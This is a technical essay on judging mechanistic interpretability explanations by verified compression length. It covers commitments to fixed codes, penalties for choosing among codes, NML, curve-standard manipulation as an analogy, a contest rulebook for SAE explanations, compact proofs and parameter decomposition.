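A cryptographic hash can prove that the rules were fixed in advance. The checker puts everything into one file and publishes its SHA-256 hash somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash, and a match shows that the file hasn't changed. Explainers need the decoder in order to search for short descriptions, so the checker should publish it in full. Publishing only the hash is useful for material that has to stay secret for a while, such as the test texts.

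If the secret text is one of a million public articles, an explainer can hash all of them and see which one matches the published hash. Adding 256 random bits to the file before hashing prevents this. A dishonest checker could also publish the hashes of 100 rulebooks and later reveal only the one that favours a friend. A contest should therefore have a single hash, published where people would notice any others.

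A public network such as GPT-2 already exists, so the checker can't fix the code before the network is made, but can still fix it before choosing the texts. Any saving then can't come from picking a code that happens to suit those texts, although the code may still suit GPT-2 better than another network.

### Paying for a choice among codes

A single frozen code can be too rigid, since nobody knows in advance how many bits a feature value needs. The checker can instead publish a list of M lossless codes and let the explainer pick one after seeing the target. The file then begins with the number of the chosen code. Grünwald gives the resulting length as

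L(x) = min L_j(x) + log2 M,

where j runs over the M codes. The decoder reads the number first and then knows how to read the rest, so the combination is an ordinary prefix code.

The same charge of log2 M bits follows from probabilities. Each code on its own saves k bits or more by chance with probability at most 2^(−k), so the probability that at least one of the M codes does so is at most M · 2^(−k). Subtracting log2 M bits from the saving and applying the single-code bound gives the same bound.

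Suppose the list has 8 precisions for the feature values, 8 for the dictionary, 4 codes for the names of the active features and 3 distributions for the residual. That makes 768 combinations, so naming one takes log2 768, or about 9.6 bits (10 if the number of bits must be whole). With one code fixed in advance, the probability of saving 20 bits by chance is at most about one in a million. If the explainer can choose the best of the 768 codes, that limit rises to one in 1,365, and the explainer must save 29.6 bits to bring it back to one in a million.

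If the explainer chooses one code for the whole file, stating that choice adds 9.6 bits in total. Choosing again for every token adds 9.6 bits per token, about a seventh of the 69 bits per token that the SAE for GPT-2 saved when its description included the residual.

Contestants in the compression challenge at Aveiro had to record such choices in their compressed files, where they counted toward the size, because the decoders would not have worked otherwise. As Ribeiro and colleagues describe, G7-V10 compares several methods for each block of a file and records which one it used. Another entry, G1-V22, uses trained classifiers to pick a chain of transformations, but its file contains only the chosen chain because that is all the decoder needs.

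Naming some codes on the list can take fewer bits than naming others. If the checker expects one of the 768 to suit most targets, naming that code can take 1 bit and naming any other can take 10.6. If the list has no end, the file can give the code's number in the simple prefix code for whole numbers, which takes about 20 bits for the 768th. The decoder can also average the probabilities from all the codes. This never takes more bits than picking the best code and stating its number, and it takes fewer when several codes do well. If 48 of the 768 tied for first place, the bits added for the choice would fall from 9.6 to 4. But the decoder would have to run all 768 codes to compute the average.

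Any description without the explanation must be allowed to choose from the same list of codes. Adding 9.6 bits per file for the choice can't offset an advantage such as the 80 bits per token saved by a Laplace code that only the explainer may use.

The charge covers a choice among lossless codes for one target, but changing the tolerance changes the target. Leaving a 7% error uncharged saved the SAE for GPT-2 about 3,900 bits per token, far more than any charge based on the number of available tolerances. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, avoid the problem by fixing a threshold for faithfulness first and then looking for the least complex explanation that meets it. They can set the threshold separately because the network is fully known, whereas a scientist with noisy measurements doesn't know how much of the data to explain. A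 checker interested in several tolerances can run a separate comparison for each.

The charge also doesn't cover a decoder that the explainer writes freely. There are about 2^(ℓ+1) programs of up to ℓ bits, and the logarithm of that number is about ℓ + 1. Specifying the choice of a program therefore takes about as many bits as the program itself, which is 8 million bits for a 1 MB decoder.

Choosing among targets needs its own correction, because an explainer who searches 10,000 neurons and reports the one with the largest saving has had 10,000 chances to get a large saving by luck. For N targets, the bound becomes N · M · 2^(−k), so searching 10,000 neurons takes another 13.3 bits off the saving.

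### Codes chosen by a criterion

A list of codes still depends on whoever wrote it. For many statistical models, a checker can instead use a mathematical criterion to choose the code whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the number of extra bits a code uses compared with the best code in hindsight.

Two coin flips show how this works when the coin can have any fixed probability of heads. If both flips come up heads, the best coin in hindsight always lands heads and gives this result a probability of 1. Two tails also get a probability of 1 from their best coin. For one head and one tail, the best coin is fair and gives each order a probability of 1/4. These four probabilities add up to 2.5, but a code's probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so no code can match the best coin on every result. Dividing each by 2.5 gives valid probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Every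 result then takes log2 2.5, or about 1.32, more bits than with its best coin.

The general form is Yuri Shtarkov's normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code, from 1987:

P(x) = P(x | best θ for x) / S, with S = Σ P(y | best θ for y),

where θ stands for the parameters of the model and the sum runs over all possible data y. The regret is log2 S for every x. No other code has a smaller worst case. Any different distribution must give at least one x a lower probability than NML does, because both add up to 1, and for that x its regret is larger than log2 S.

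For 100 flips, one can group the sequences by their number of heads h:

S = Σ C(100, h) · (h/100)^h · (1 − h/100)^(100−h) ≈ 13.2,

where C(100, h) is the number of sequences with h heads. The regret is log2 13.2, or about 3.7 bits. The table compares NML with a two-part code that first states the number of heads and with the prequential code that uses the probability (a + 1)/(n + 2).

| Heads in 100 flips | Best coin in hindsight | Two-part code | Prequential code | NML |
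|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 72.2 | 78.9 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| 50 | 100 | 106.7 | 103.0 | 103.7 |

The prequential code is slightly shorter than NML for ordinary sequences but 3 bits longer for the most one-sided ones. Only NML has the same regret for every sequence. That regret is about 7.0 bits for 10,000 flips, only a little over 3 bits more than for 100 flips.

Grünwald argues that NML removes the arbitrariness of ad hoc codes. *Theory as data compression* states that the complexity term of NML depends "only on the model as a set of distributions". Describing a coin by its odds instead of its probability of heads therefore gives exactly the same lengths. Grünwald also interprets log2 S as the logarithm of the number of distributions in the model that one can tell apart with the available data.

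A parameter count can miss differences between models that NML measures. Grünwald gives an example from psychology, where two laws with two parameters each relate a physical quantity, such as light intensity, to its perceived strength. Stevens's law is y = ax^b, and Fechner's is y = a ln(x + b). Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law with added noise. Stevens's law still fitted better in 67% of them, because it can fit more patterns. A code with a fixed number of bits per parameter adds the same number of bits for both laws, whereas NML adds more for Stevens's law.

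NML can fix part of the code for an explanation. For example, suppose a feature fires on Canadian cities, with 1,000 tokens inside the category and 99,000 outside. This form of explanation needs a firing rate for each group. Applying NML to each group adds 5.3 + 8.6, or about 14, bits, and the checker doesn't have to choose how many digits to use for the rates. NML doesn't provide a length for the phrase "Canadian cities", so somebody still has to choose the set of possible categories and a code for naming them.

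Grünwald accepts that with infinitely many models to choose from, every valid code must give some models shorter descriptions than others, though he considers this a far milder problem than the freedom to use any code. The sum S can also be infinite, for instance for a Gaussian whose mean may be any number. *Entropic Strict Minimum Message Length and Its Connections to PAC-Bayes and NML* (2026) lists the usual substitutes, which restrict the parameters, condition on part of the data or give some parameter values more weight. Each involves another choice, but the effect can be small. For example, if the checker limits a Gaussian's mean to a certain range, doubling that range adds only one bit to the code length.

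Nobody can compute S for a whole SAE, because the sum would require finding the best SAE for every possible set of activations. Grünwald also warns that MDL methods sometimes choose badly when none of the available models is close to the process that produced the data, which may well be the usual case for explanations of a neural network.

### Rankings that survive several codes

If no criterion singles out one code, the checker can score each explanation under several codes and accept a ranking only if it is the same under all of them. ARC's full explanation of the circuit that always outputs TRUE passes this test because it scored best in all three languages. The ranking of the two partial explanations fails, and so does the ranking of "days of the week" and "ends in day".

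Which of the two SAEs for GPT-2 takes fewer bits also depends on the code. The first has 65 active features out of 25,000, and the second has 50 out of about a million. Depending on the code, the first takes between 34 fewer and 101 more bits per token than the second. A checker should report this range and declare no winner.

If a checker requires an explanation to save k bits under every code on the list, the test against chance needs no charge for the number of codes. An explanation that passes must save k bits under the first code, and the probability of that happening by chance is at most 2^(−k).

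The rule's weakness is that one strange code can block any ranking. For almost any pair of explanations, someone can build a universal machine that has the worse one built in and so gives it the shorter description. The checker therefore has to fix the list of codes beforehand and keep it short.

Rankings can also change with the data. Among the extra files that Ribeiro and colleagues tested after the contest, G9-V1 compressed a human genome best, while G2-V3 did best on an XML bibliography. The set of compressors that no rival beat on both speed and size also differed between the public and hidden files. An explanation should therefore outscore its rivals on several kinds of text as well as under several codes.

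### Who chooses the frozen code?

A code can be public and fixed in advance but still biased, because its designer may have tried many versions first. Cryptographers know this problem from elliptic curves. Many websites and browsers agree on secret keys by calculating with points on a curve, usually one of a few from published standards. If whoever selects a standard curve secretly knows how to break a small fraction of all curves, they can select one of those.

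The US standards agency NIST derived its curves by hashing seeds that it did not explain. In 1999, M. Scott objected that someone who could break one curve in a million would only have to try a million seeds. He suggested using the digits of π instead. Brainpool, a German consortium, later derived its curves from digits of π and e. Cryptographers call such constants "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers" because they seem to leave no room for tricks.

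Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, measured how much room they do leave. As a harmless stand-in for a secret weakness, they required the digits BADA55 to appear in one of the curve's coefficients, written in base 16. The probability of this is about 2^(−17). They then listed procedures that looked as natural as Brainpool's, with these options:

- 17 constants and their reciprocals
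- about 3 ways to turn a constant into bits
- 10 hash functions
- 9 ways to combine the constant with a counter
- 12 formats for the input of the hash function
- 8 ways to derive one coefficient's seed from the other's.

Together, these choices give almost a million procedures, or about 2^20. A computer cluster searched them in a few hours, and quite a few produced the string. One of those starts from cos(1), uses the strongest version of the newest standard hash function, and has a respectable justification for every step. Bernstein and colleagues report that people who see only one such procedure find it extremely hard to imagine how many others were possible.

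*Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) gives the general rule that if each curve has probability ε of being weak, someone who can choose from N curves has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N of finding a weak one, or about Nε when Nε is small. This has the same form as M · 2^(−k), so the freedom to choose among 2^20 procedures offsets 20 of the k bits.

Requiring the simplest curve does little to limit the designer's choice. Bernstein and colleagues considered rules that take the smallest coefficient meeting certain conditions, without any hash function or constant. They counted 294,912 combinations of conditions that a designer could defend, or 18.2 bits. Requiring the fastest curve left fewer than 960 options, or under 9.9 bits, because anyone can measure speed. Their main example of a fast curve, Curve25519, is Bernstein's own design, so he isn't neutral about this criterion. They knew of no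 proposal that left only one curve, and they don't claim that anyone has sabotaged a standard.

Bernstein and colleagues also found that most of Brainpool's standard curves didn't come from its published procedure. When they programmed the procedure for the 224-bit curve, they got a different curve. A description that does produce the standard curves appeared a few years after the original, but they found no mention of the discrepancy. Possibly nobody had tried to reproduce the curves. A published rule offers little protection until someone outside the group that published it has followed it and got the same result.

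A designer has even more power over a code for activations. An attacker needs a great many of the procedures for curves because each has only a small chance of helping, but the effects of precision, or of encoding features as a list or a catalogue number, are predictable. At 7 bits per value, the choice between list and catalogue number alone moved the comparison of the two SAEs by 89 bits per token.

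The study of curves suggests choosing the code by something people can measure. The checker could use the code that gives the shortest total length on activations from other, older networks. Someone still has to select those networks, but the options are fewer and easier to see. Alternatively, rival explainers could agree on the code before they see the target, since each has a reason to look for a bias in favour of the other.

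### A rulebook for explanations of activations

The following rules combine these remedies for a contest in which explainers describe the activations of one layer of a network.

1. **Target:** The checker names the network and the layer, and converts every activation to a whole number with a published rounding step. If the rules allow errors, they limit the error on each token as well as the average, so that nobody can drop a rare feature entirely.
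2. **Texts:** Explainers receive practice texts. The checker selects separate test texts, adds random bits to the file and publishes its hash. Each set of test texts serves for one round only.
3. **Submission:** Before the checker reveals the test texts, each explainer submits an explanation, such as a dictionary with its feature names, and an encoder that turns new activations into a message.
4. **Decoding:** The checker runs the encoder on the test activations and then the decoder on the resulting message, in isolation and with fixed limits on time and memory. The decoder uses whole-number arithmetic only. One token outside the permitted error makes the submission invalid.
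5. **Counting:** The length includes the explanation, the message, all choices from the published list of codes and any program code that the explainer adds to the decoder. It doesn't include the encoder, because the decoder never uses it.
6. **Competitors:** An explanation has to beat the best code on the list that uses no explanation, with the same tolerance. It also has to beat the network's own weights sent together with the text.
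7. **Control:** The explainer's whole procedure runs again on a network with the same architecture but random weights.
8. **Result:** The checker publishes the lengths under every code on the list, including those of the losing submissions, and declares a winner only if one explanation leads under all of them.

The first rule also separates descriptions of different targets, whose lengths shouldn't be ranked together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that SAEs are meant to produce short descriptions of activations, while its own method is meant to produce short descriptions of the weights that matter for each input. Neither is the same as a short description of the computation.

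Whole-number arithmetic is restrictive, since researchers train and run SAEs with floating-point numbers, but the neural network inside G9-V1 showed that it is feasible. An explainer can train an SAE as usual and round the dictionary at the end.

The control shows how much of a saving comes from training. Even with random weights, a network responds differently to different tokens, and common words repeatedly produce the same patterns. An explanation can compress those patterns without describing anything the network learned. If a method saves 69 bits per token on the trained network and 60 on the random one, at most 9 bits are a sign of learned structure. The rounding step should follow the same rule for both networks, for example a fixed fraction of the typical activation, because the two may produce numbers of very different sizes. The random weights should also come from a long secret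 seed, because an explainer who found the seed, as G7-V10 did for file D, could describe all the weights in a few bytes.

These rules would be hard for existing SAEs to meet. At about 370,000 tokens, the point where GPT-2's weights and the text together become shorter than the raw activations, an SAE has to save about 363 bits per token to offset the length of its dictionary. The SAE for GPT-2 saves an estimated 69 bits per token with a list of feature names and about 370 with catalogue numbers, so it would clearly fail with the list and come close to a tie with the catalogue.

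### New kinds of concept

One objection to a frozen code is that it favours the concepts its designer already had. Fel and colleagues built artificial data out of known shapes, such as circles and spheres, that each occupy several dimensions. Their block-sparse featurizers recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape, out of a best possible 99%. An ordinary SAE broke the shapes into separate directions and recovered about 53%. A checker who had frozen a code for single directions would have made the better explanation look worse, because the code would have required naming every direction separately. With 16 active blocks of three directions each, that would add 333 bits to every token.

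The rulebook limits this penalty by letting explainers add program code to the decoder and counting its length in the score. If a routine for blocks takes 20,000 bits, it saves that many bits after about 60 tokens. A new concept must therefore save at least as many bits as its definition takes, as must any model in a two-part code.

A routine of 20,000 bits can never shorten the total for a single neuron whose description takes 126 bits. The checker can instead score explanations of many neurons together, so that a routine shared by 10,000 neurons adds two bits to each. A later edition of the code can also include blocks from the start, and the checker can then rescore the old explanations. The bound on chance savings will hold only for targets chosen after the new edition, because its designers have seen the earlier ones.

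The objection still has some merit. An explainer has to write a decoder routine before a good idea can improve the score, and a concept that helps with only a few neurons may save fewer bits than the routine adds.

### Optimising against a fixed score

Another objection is that people, and especially AI systems, tend to optimise for a fixed score and nothing else. With real decoding, much of this effort is harmless, because tricks such as the invalid probabilities in Parameter Golf no longer lower the score. If only a shorter file that still reproduces the target can improve the score, an explainer who cares only about the score has to find such a file.

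Explainers can still exploit the score. They will learn how much error the tolerance permits and use all of it, so the limit on each token matters more when people are competing. They will also learn from feedback. Someone who submits 1,000 variants and keeps the best one has used the hidden texts to make a choice of about 10 bits, so the checker should use the test texts only once.

The checker can publish several codes and pick one at random after the deadline to score the explanations, which makes it less rewarding to exploit the quirks of any one code. Explainers then have to submit an encoder for each code, and their best strategy is an explanation that is short under all of them. This doesn't help against a weakness that all the codes share. If every code has short names for common English categories, explainers will describe neurons in those terms whether or not the network uses them.

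## Does a verified short description amount to a good explanation?

A file can pass every check on its length and accuracy without helping a reader understand the network. Weights in a common 16-bit format contain only about 11 bits of information each, so a suitable lossless compressor can shrink a weight file by almost a third. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) remark that a zip file doesn't obviously give anyone more understanding than the original file. They conclude that explanations are compressions that help someone understand.

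A description may also take too long to decode. AlphaZero's game rules, learning algorithm and random seed make a very short description of its weights, but a reader has to repeat the whole training run to recover them, and then has the same unexplained network as before. Levin's penalty for running time barely changes the score, because it grows only with the logarithm of the time.

Finally, a description can produce the right outputs by a different method from the one the network uses. A network that finds the largest of four numbers might compare them in pairs or keep a running maximum, and a program that uses either method reproduces every answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate results of the explanation to match the network's activations at each layer.

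### Explaining a circuit or replacing it

ARC's circuit that always outputs TRUE shows that a short, accurate description can fail to be a good explanation. When a reader asked how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length (MDL), Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that the MDL principle selects a model for a set of data. If the data are the circuit's 256 outputs, it selects a trivial circuit that ignores its inputs and outputs TRUE. This trivial circuit describes the outputs perfectly but, unlike ARC's 23-bit explanation, doesn't explain why the original arrangement of gates never outputs FALSE.

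Making the gates the target doesn't fully solve the problem. In ARC's language the circuit has 15 gates and 30 wires, each with two options, so writing it out takes 45 bits. A code with eight named relations between the two halves needs only 26 bits: one for the last gate, 22 for the upper half and three to select the relation "negated". The decoder can rebuild the exact circuit from these bits, but the reader still has to use De Morgan's laws to work out that the output is always TRUE. Surprise accounting scores the explanation of that property directly, but much of the method is still informal, so a checker can't yet apply it to an arbitrary explanation.

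### Features that make sense one at a time

Besides a short description length, Ayonrinde and colleagues require independent additivity, meaning that a reader can understand each feature of an SAE separately. The SAE's reconstruction is a sum in which a feature with a given value contributes the same amount whichever other features are active. A checker can test this by decoding the features one by one and comparing the sum with the joint reconstruction. A zip file fails the test because a stretch from the middle usually can't be decoded without the part before it. GPT-2 with its input text also fails, because the effect of one word on later activations depends on the other words.

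Keeping the features separate in the code as well can make the message longer. For the earlier pair of features that coincide on 8% of tokens, separate encoding takes 0.94 bits per token, while a joint code that uses the overlap takes 0.68. The extra 0.26 bits per token make it possible to read each feature's record alone.

The condition excludes little by itself. GPT-2's 768 raw activations satisfy it, since each number sets one coordinate independently of the rest. A checker therefore has to combine the condition with a length score, and that score still depends on the earlier choices about precision, feature names and tolerated error.

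### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ask the explainer for a proof instead of a compressed file. The proof must show that the network answers at least a certain share of questions correctly. They propose that someone who understands a network should be able to prove this with less computation than trying every input takes.

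Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has a single attention head, a component that sets how much the model draws on each position in the input. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs. They found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number, and then copies what it attends to.

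They turned this understanding into 102 proof strategies. The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. The "cubic" proof shows that checking inputs with at most three different numbers is enough. The shorter, "sub-cubic" proofs also simplify parts of the model and assume the worst case for whatever the simplification leaves out.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
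|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.9 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9 |

The averaging trick shows how a little knowledge can tighten a bound. Suppose one part of a model contributes y to a sum and another contributes −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but taking the worst case of each part separately gives 0 and −10, for a total of −10. Moving the average effect of y from the second part into the first before taking the worst cases gives the correct total. In the sub-cubic proof, this step doubles the guaranteed accuracy.

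A checker can verify such a proof by rerunning the computation. Gross and colleagues proved once, for every network of this architecture, that the computation never returns more than the true accuracy. A wrong interpretation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. They measure a proof by the number of operations rather than by file size, because a program for the brute-force proof is only a few lines long. This measure penalises slow descriptions much more heavily than Levin's, under which brute force would score only 26 bits higher than the sub-cubic proof.

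Gross and colleagues also looked for a link between short proofs and understanding. For each proof, they counted the free numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour after accepting the structure the proof assumes. The count falls from 2^30 for brute force to 2^14 for the cubic proof and 2^13 for the sub-cubic one. Some of this drop is automatic, since a proof that assumes more structure has fewer cases to compute. Less obviously, proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds on models that fitted the simplified account of attention better. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the quality of this fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

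The score still has two parts, the number of operations a proof takes and the accuracy it guarantees, with no fixed rule for weighing one against the other. The cubic proof takes 16 times as many operations as the sub-cubic one and guarantees 25 percentage points more accuracy, so someone has to decide which is better. Someone also has to choose the property to prove. A proof about accuracy gives little information about how the model fails on the remaining inputs.

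Noise is a harder problem. Gross and colleagues could approximate the matrix that controls attention by its main direction with only a small error. But when they approximated each of the matrices that are multiplied to produce it, and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee useless. ARC, which funded the work, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable for this reason. It prefers estimates that assume no structure beyond what the explanation describes.

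In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list two later works on compact proofs, Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025). They consider the method promising because it accounts for many of the qualities they look for in an explanation. It can also evaluate any explanation that describes a causal mechanism, whatever its source. They add that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

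### Describing the weights

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), Braun and colleagues' method for splitting a network's weights into simple components, addresses the wrong-route problem by describing the weights themselves. Training pushes the sum of the components towards the original weights. For each input, APD also selects the components with the highest estimated influence and trains them to reproduce the network's output without the others. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the components to match some of the hidden activations, because components can otherwise reach the right output by a different computation.

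The tests of APD used toy networks with known mechanisms. One network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, and APD found a component for each function, although some components also contained part of a second function. Another network represents 40 features in ten dimensions, and the components APD found for it pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 6% too small.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) call APD impractical because it takes too much computation and is sensitive to its settings. Their replacement uses rank-one matrices and learns to predict which components matter for an input, whereas APD selects a preset number, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends the approach to a language model with 67 million weights, in which about 205 of the roughly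 10,000 components in use matter for any given token.

The same paper gives an example of a decomposition that passes the simpler tests but is worthless. It has one component for each text in the training set, which produces exactly the network's output on that text and is marked as important only there. One more component, never marked as important, makes the components sum to the original weights. Each text then needs only one component and every output is correct, but the decomposition is a lookup table that could have been made without examining the network.

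To exclude such tables, the paper requires that the unimportant components can be switched off, fully or partly, in any combination without changing the output. In the lookup table, leaving the components for other texts switched on generally ruins the result. A checker can't try every combination, since 9,767 unimportant components allow 2^9,767 on-off settings for a single token, so the paper uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging one. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, but after 320 steps it was 40.2. A checker can therefore verify only that a decomposition withstands a search of a certain strength.

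The paper also argues that demanding complete robustness would be a mistake. A network may contain many inactive circuits that each add a little noise, some positive and some negative. An optimiser that removes only the negative contributions can make the total noise large enough to change the output, even if the decomposition is sensible. Whoever tests a decomposition therefore has to choose how strong a search it must withstand, and the paper gives no fully satisfying answer.

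Naming the 205 components that matter for one token takes about 1,440 bits, even with a catalogue number, while the token itself takes at most 15.6 bits. For a long enough text, the original weights and the text would therefore reproduce the network's outputs in fewer bits than the decomposition. The decomposition's extra bits are useful only to someone who wants to know which parts of the weights produce the outputs. The paper acknowledges that researchers lack a general measure of how simple a component's computation is, and that rank is one choice among several.

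### Parts, wiring and human concepts

In the compositional account that Gauderis and colleagues published in May 2026, explanations of a model's parts must add up to an explanation of the whole. The account treats a model as a wiring diagram with a function in each box, and an explanation gives every box a label. The label must fit both the box's place in the diagram and its observed behaviour. It must also contain enough detail to rebuild the box's function within a set tolerance. The label "a mathematical function" fails this last requirement because it is true of every box and too vague to rebuild any of them.

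Among the explanations that meet these conditions, the account prefers the one with the lowest total length:

L = L(wiring) + Σ L(part) + L(interpretation),

where the sum runs over the parts. The last term is the cost of connecting the parts to concepts that the reader already has. A checker with a fixed code can count the bits for the wiring and the parts, and can measure the error of each rebuilt function. The interpretation term depends on the reader, and nobody has a procedure for computing it.

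The interpretation term can change which explanation has the shorter total description. Suppose a new decomposition shortens the wiring and parts from 10,000 bits to 8,000, but its parts are so unfamiliar that the interpretation term rises from 500 bits to 3,000. The total rises from 10,500 bits to 11,000. Gauderis and colleagues state the general rule as a "parsimony criterion", under which compression improves an explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to the interpretation.

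One proposal is to satisfy the criterion by choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to decompositions that people find easier to interpret. Every further compression then provably lowers the total. But the designer of such a code must already know which decompositions people find easier to interpret. In practice, the designer would have to guess, for example by favoring sparse or low-dimensional parts.

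Gauderis and colleagues also give too little attention to small errors in the parts. They write that rebuilding every part recovers the behaviour of the whole. This holds if each part is rebuilt exactly, but if each is rebuilt only to within a tolerance, the errors can grow. If each of 12 successive layers can double the error it receives, an error introduced by the first layer can be 2,048 times larger at the end. A checker should therefore also measure the error of the assembled model.

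Gauderis and colleagues also note that ordinary description length assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. They suggest that later work could use epiplexity, a measure designed for observers with limited computing power. This would address the problem of descriptions that take too long to expand.

### What a bit count covers

Philosophers of science have lists of qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect these "explanatory virtues" and give mathematical definitions for most of them, which makes it possible to see how many a bit count includes. One is being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation E has this virtue if no small change to it increases

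log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k(E) measures its complexity. With base-2 logarithms and description length as the measure of complexity, this expression is the length of a two-part code with a minus sign in front. An explanation is therefore hard to vary if no small edit shortens the total description.

A checker can test how small edits change a short explanation's score by trying them all. "Fires on Canadian cities" has 24 characters, so with 256 possible characters there are about 12,600 ways to insert, delete or replace one character or swap two adjacent ones. The result still depends on the language the explanation is written in, because a small edit in English may be a large one in a programming language.

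Another virtue, fruitfulness, is the probability an explanation assigns to data its author didn't have, and a checker can measure it with hidden texts. An explanation earns credit for unification, the ability to connect many observations, when one routine shortens the descriptions of many neurons. But a bit count doesn't test whether an explanation gives an unbroken chain of causes inside the network, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi require of any mechanistic explanation. They also rated four existing methods, including SAEs and compact proofs, by their own rubric, and none did well on unification.

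### Explanations for whom?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise a deeper objection in their philosophical paper. They argue that the best explanation depends on which concepts the reader already has and what the reader wants to do. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly may need only a simple account, while someone who has to guarantee its safety needs a more precise one. Even a method that seems neutral relies on a theory. A researcher who uses an SAE, for instance, assumes that features are sparse and add up linearly.

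But a checker can make many of these differences explicit. The code represents the reader's concepts, and the target and permitted error represent the reader's purpose. If biologists and programmers use different categories, a checker can publish a code for each group and report two lengths. Anyone can recompute both lengths, though neither is the true measure of the explanation's quality. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves want researchers to share reproducible, quantitative results, even though people will weigh them differently.

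A compression score can show that an explanation of a neuron is false, even if a reader finds it plausible. It doesn't measure whether the reader will understand a true explanation, because no published code accounts for a reader's patience or ability to follow a long argument. The score is therefore more useful for rejecting explanations than for choosing between two that pass.

### Do shorter descriptions get better ratings?

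The obvious test is to score the same explanations in bits and by readers' ratings, and see whether the two agree. The work behind these proposals offers only indirect evidence. Ayonrinde and colleagues found that the shortest descriptions of handwritten digits used pen strokes, which look sensible to a person, but they used one small dataset. Gross and colleagues compared proof length with a count of free numbers rather than with readers' ratings. Gauderis and colleagues cite practical experience that compression often gives interpretable results.

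*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does include automated ratings. A language model was shown several inputs that activate a component and one that doesn't, and had to pick out the one that doesn't. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The same test was applied to the features of transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate a layer's computation. The components scored about as well as features from transcoders trained to match each layer's activations, and better than features from transcoders trained to match the model's final output. These results compare methods and don't relate the scores to description length.

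Ignoring components with an estimated importance below 0.1 drastically improved the scores. It also shortened the description, with fewer active components for each token, and the model's loss rose only from 2.94 to 2.95. But the threshold also removes doubtful examples from the test, so part of the improvement may come from easier questions.
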